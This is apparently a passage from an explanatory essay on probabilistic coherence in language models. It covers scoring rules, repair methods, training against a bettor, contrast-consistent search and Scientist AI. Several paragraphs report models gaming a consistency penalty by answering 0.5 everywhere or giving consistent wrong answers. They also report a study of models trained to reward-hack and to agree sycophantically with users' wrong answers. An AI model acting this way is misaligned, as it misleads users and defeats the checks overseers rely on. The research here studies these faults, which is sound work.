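In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent replacement that scores better in every possible outcome, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. De Finetti began this line of work with the Brier score. The 2007 theorem covers every continuous "proper" scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state exactly what they believe.

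### Why the adjustment works

Imagine a graph with the German probability on the horizontal axis and the European probability on the vertical one. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs of probabilities fill the triangle between them. The model's answers, (0.5, 0.3), lie outside it. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the answers to the point for the actual outcome, and moving from outside a triangle to its nearest point brings you closer to all three corners. In general,

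new score ≤ old score − (distance moved)².

Here the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, which is the improvement in the two least favourable outcomes. No other adjustment can guarantee a larger improvement. If the true chances were 0.4 and 0.4, answering 0.4 and 0.4 would give the best possible expected score, and even that would improve on the original answers by only 0.02 on average.

For a containment gap of size g, the guaranteed gain is g²/2. A gap of 0.2 guarantees 0.02, but a gap of 0.02 guarantees only 0.0002. A bettor's guaranteed profit falls in proportion to the gap, whereas the gain in accuracy falls with its square, so repairing the small violations typical of good models promises almost nothing. (Giving coherent people more weight in a group forecast can achieve more, because their coherence may be a sign that they know the subject.)

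The benefit of an adjustment also depends on the scoring rule. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, since someone who believes 0.6 can expect a slightly better score by announcing 0.65. Under absolute error, the adjustment to 0.4 improves the score only if another European company wins. The best adjustment varies even among proper rules because, as *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains, each rule has its own measure of distance. For logarithmic scores, the nearest coherent answers in the contract example are both about 0.396, the same prices the trader chose in Paleka and colleagues' market-maker calculation.

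### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers the total score, so an individual answer can get worse. If a German company wins, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the squared error on that question from 0.25 to 0.36. The total score still improves because the answer about Europe improves by more.

It also assumes that the tester has the logical relation right. Jev gave a probability of 1 to "pay bill" and 0 to "banking" for the request about the electricity bill. The smallest change that makes these coherent would set both to 0.5. Under the dataset's hierarchy, both labels are correct, so the total score improves from 1 to 0.5. But if "banking" in its everyday sense doesn't cover the request, the change worsens a perfect score of 0 to 0.5.

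The theorem also does not cover every method of repair or every measure of accuracy. When Joy rebuilt answers through the parent category, one system became more accurate and the other less so. This is compatible with the theorem because Joy did not move to the nearest coherent answers and counted correct labels instead of using Brier scores. The repair that worsened GPT-5.1's forecasts in the study by Yuan and colleagues would contradict the theorem only if it moved the forecasts to the nearest coherent point and the score covered all the adjusted questions.

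Dragonevskiy tested a repair of this kind on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 206 pairs of related claims about the real world. Making the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1 raised the share of claims the model judged correctly from 52.7% to 61.2%. Making two versions of the same claim agree lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. Forcing agreement can turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. If the model gives a true claim 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another, changing both to 0.45 improves the total Brier score from 0.65 to 0.605, but both answers are then below 0.5, so the model misjudges both wordings instead of one.

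Dragonevskiy shows that enforcing only some of the coherence rules still improves the Brier score in every outcome, which is useful because checking full coherence takes too much computation in general. The answers that satisfy those rules form a larger region than the fully coherent ones, but that region is still convex and contains every possible outcome, so the same geometric argument applies.

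### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tried to build a better forecaster by making its probabilities coherent. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates related ones, and asks a model to give each a probability. It then finds the consistent probabilities that an imaginary trader would bet on and returns the one for the original question.

This doesn't make the forecaster fully consistent, because each question is checked against a different set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The adjusted answer to the original is about 0.55, halfway between the first two numbers, while the adjusted answer to the paraphrase is about 0.65, halfway between the last two. Applying the procedure to its own output brings the answers closer together, but the number of model calls rises quickly.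 With all ten checks, one round takes 49 calls per question. Four nested rounds would take nearly six million calls and cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

The researchers therefore tested only a few checks, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows average violations on the news questions after four rounds, along with the Brier score. Lower is better in every column.

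| Adjusted for | Opposites | Containment | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Opposites | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Opposites and paraphrases | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

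The forecaster became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on the others. Adjusting for opposites more than doubled the violations of the conditional rule. Paleka and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not reliably improve either.

Containment violations fell in every version, although none of them used the containment check. In the version that combined opposites and paraphrases, the share of containment pairs that failed fell from 10% to zero, but the Brier score got worse. A forecaster can therefore stop violating containment while becoming less accurate.

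This is compatible with the theorem because the forecaster returns only one of the adjusted answers. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.6, and the event happens. The adjustment changes these to about 0.62 and 0.38. The total Brier score for the two questions improves from 0.40 to 0.29, but the error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.14. If GPT-4o-mini is worse at judging whether something won't happen than whether it will, mixing in those answers would lower its accuracy in this way. Paraphrases are less likely to have this problem, and averaging two wordings removes some noise, which may explain the better score in that row.

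### Training against a bettor

A developer can also train a model to give consistent answers rather than repair them afterwards. Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer factual questions while penalizing it for the profit that the best possible bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. The bettor could exploit inconsistent answers about a claim and its opposite, and answers that changed between Russian and English. Dragonevskiy also trained a control model on the facts alone, without the penalty.

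In four runs with different random seeds, the bettor's median profit on opposites fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control. But two of the four runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons, which the control answered correctly 95% of the time. Dragonevskiy found two ways a model could keep the bettor from profiting without giving accurate probabilities. It could give 0.5 to everything, or it could give extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but wrong.

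Always answering 0.5 satisfies so many rules because a real probability distribution can produce those numbers. If a single fair coin settled every question, with every claim true on heads and false on tails, then A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" would all have a probability of 0.5, and so would their opposites. This doesn't work for mutually exclusive events, because they can't both be true on heads. Giving 0.5 each to a German, a French and a European winner satisfies the containment rule, but the German and French probabilities add up to 1, twice the probability of a European winner.

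To prevent the collapse, Dragonevskiy added a Brier score on claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then passed a stability test set in advance, and one of the two failures narrowly missed the threshold. The model became far more consistent, and the median profit on opposites fell to 0.0015. Accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the control. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so accuracy did not clearly change.

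Without the bettor, the added score still reduced the profit on opposites from 0.282 to 0.118, since a model that correctly identifies true claims will also identify their opposites as false. Consistency between formats improved only with the bettor.

A human doesn't have to list the exploitable pairs. In another experiment, a small network acted as the bettor and chose among four real opportunities and four decoys, all unlabeled. It learned to put 75% of its money on the real ones, up from about half, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as in the earlier experiment.

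Results were less stable at 7 billion parameters, where accuracy on factual questions fell to chance in one of four runs. In a small follow-up with different settings, this did not happen in any of four runs. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model had looked coherent partly because it was almost certain of nearly every claim, including those about fictional people and places. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, was much more confident about real content than about fictional content, as a model should be if its confidence reflects knowledge. A low incoherence score would not show this difference.

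### Coherence as a way to find the truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used consistency to look for truth inside a model instead of in its stated answers. They reasoned that truth satisfies rules that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. For example, if "a German company won" is true, its denial must be false.

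Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one that answers yes and one that answers no. It records the model's internal activity for each text and trains a simple probe to convert that activity into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that the texts are true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. It learns by minimizing the average, over all questions, of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

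The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes hedging, so a probe that always assigns 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25 per question.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also get a perfect score on this test. A probe can use any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions Germany, and give 1 and 0 when the question has that property and 0 and 1 when it does not. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe has learned nothing about who won.

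Adding the containment rule would exclude this probe, because the probe would label "a German company won" true and "a European company won" false. But no set of logical rules can exclude opinions that are consistent but mistaken. For example, a probe that tracked what a trade newspaper would report could pass every check even if the newspaper were wrong about every contract.

The feature the probe finds depends on what stands out in the model's activity. The method first removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the wording of the yes and no answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method then assumes the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge. Research from 2023 showed that this assumption can fail.

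Later work on unsupervised elicitation, which aims to draw out a model's knowledge without giving it correct answers, applies a similar idea to the labels a model assigns. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues search for labels that satisfy simple logical rules and that the model can predict from one another, then train the model on them. On tasks such as checking solutions to maths problems, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels. The objection to contrast-consistent search still applies, because labels based on a consistent misconception can also be predicted from one another. The method should work best where the truth is the most prominent pattern the model has learned.

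### The case for training on self-consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency anyway. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't directly penalize a fault that appears only when someone compares two answers. A probability of 0.5 for a German winner may look reasonable, and so may 0.3 for a European one. They propose adding a second term to the training objective:

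ordinary score + λ × consistency score.

For containment, the consistency score could be 0 if the pair obeys the rule and −1 if it doesn't, with λ setting how much consistency counts. They hope that training on many such relations would teach models to be consistent in general, much as training on varied instructions teaches them to follow new ones.

One objection is that someone still has to decide which questions are related and how. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers are compatible is usually easier than producing the right answer, and that models can do much of the checking. They accept that a model could score well on consistency with useless answers, as two of Dragonevskiy's runs did, so they recommend keeping the ordinary score. They leave open whether the training would make models too rigid on tasks where the answer should depend on context.

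Making a model more consistent can also reinforce a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 open models that they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. But they usually increased sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

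Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that come and go when the prompt changes, and strengthens those that are stable. However, much of the reduction in unstable faults also occurred when they trained each model on its own outputs without selecting for consistency. If the same pattern holds for probabilities, training should remove a coherence violation caused by random variation between wordings more easily than a false belief that affects every related answer.

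### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes consistency part of Scientist AI, a proposed system from the research organization LawZero that would predict what is true without pursuing goals of its own. The system's main component, the Predictor, learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of prior beliefs and a fixed body of evidence.

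According to Potash, the training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities among possible explanations of the evidence, and only the posterior minimizes it. A consistency penalty alone lacks this second property, because a model that always answers 0.5, or that is consistently wrong, may have no inconsistencies to remove. Such a model will not match the posterior unless the evidence supports its answers.

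The design also changes how evidence enters training. If a trade newspaper predicts that a German company will win, the data would record that the newspaper made this claim and leave its truth as a separate question. This could help with the inconsistency that comes from learning from authors who disagree, because the model would no longer have to answer as if it were one of them. So far, though, Bengio and colleagues have specified only what the system that labels the data must do, and have not given a finished algorithm. They also accept that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior beliefs are bad.

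The Predictor can answer directly or by averaging over possible explanations. For the signalling contract, it might estimate how likely the buyer is to insist on German rail standards, estimate a German company's chances in each case, and combine the results. Bengio and colleagues expect averaging to make answers more coherent and help the Predictor generalize.

Potash compared similar routes in seven current models that had not received this training. The combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. It reduced the average error for three of the seven models, by at most 0.07 in log-odds. Averaging over explanations therefore doesn't improve accuracy by itself. The model also has to estimate the explanations' probabilities well, which the proposed training is meant to teach.

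### Whether a check still works as a warning after training

A consistency check can reveal a model's errors when the model hasn't been trained to pass it. Potash found that larger gaps go with larger errors in models without such training. Training a model to close the gaps could weaken that relation, since the model can close a gap either by correcting the wrong answer or by changing the right answer to match the wrong one.

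The check loses value only when a model passes it. A failure is still informative, because Kato proved that a violation on average implies miscalibration for any forecaster, regardless of training.

Keeping some checks out of training helps only if they differ enough from the ones the developer used. The containment check would have been falsely reassuring about ArbitrageForecaster, because containment violations fell even in the two versions that became less accurate. Results on the conditional check got worse in both of those versions, but also in the paraphrase version, which became more accurate. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary search for new checks that the model is likely to fail, so that developers can't just train it to pass a fixed list.

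Rewording a trained check also helps show how much of the improvement depends on the original wording. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, then expressed the opposite of each claim with a phrase that had not appeared in training. The median profit rose from almost exactly zero to 0.005, still far below the control's 0.126. Most of the improvement carried over to the new phrase, but part of it was specific to the old one.

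Even with these precautions, developers still need to test the model on questions with known answers. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the best run kept its accuracy on both facts and chained comparisons, and its profit on opposites was 0.006. The average across all four runs, including the two that had collapsed, was 0.003, so a developer who chose the most consistent run would not have chosen the best one.
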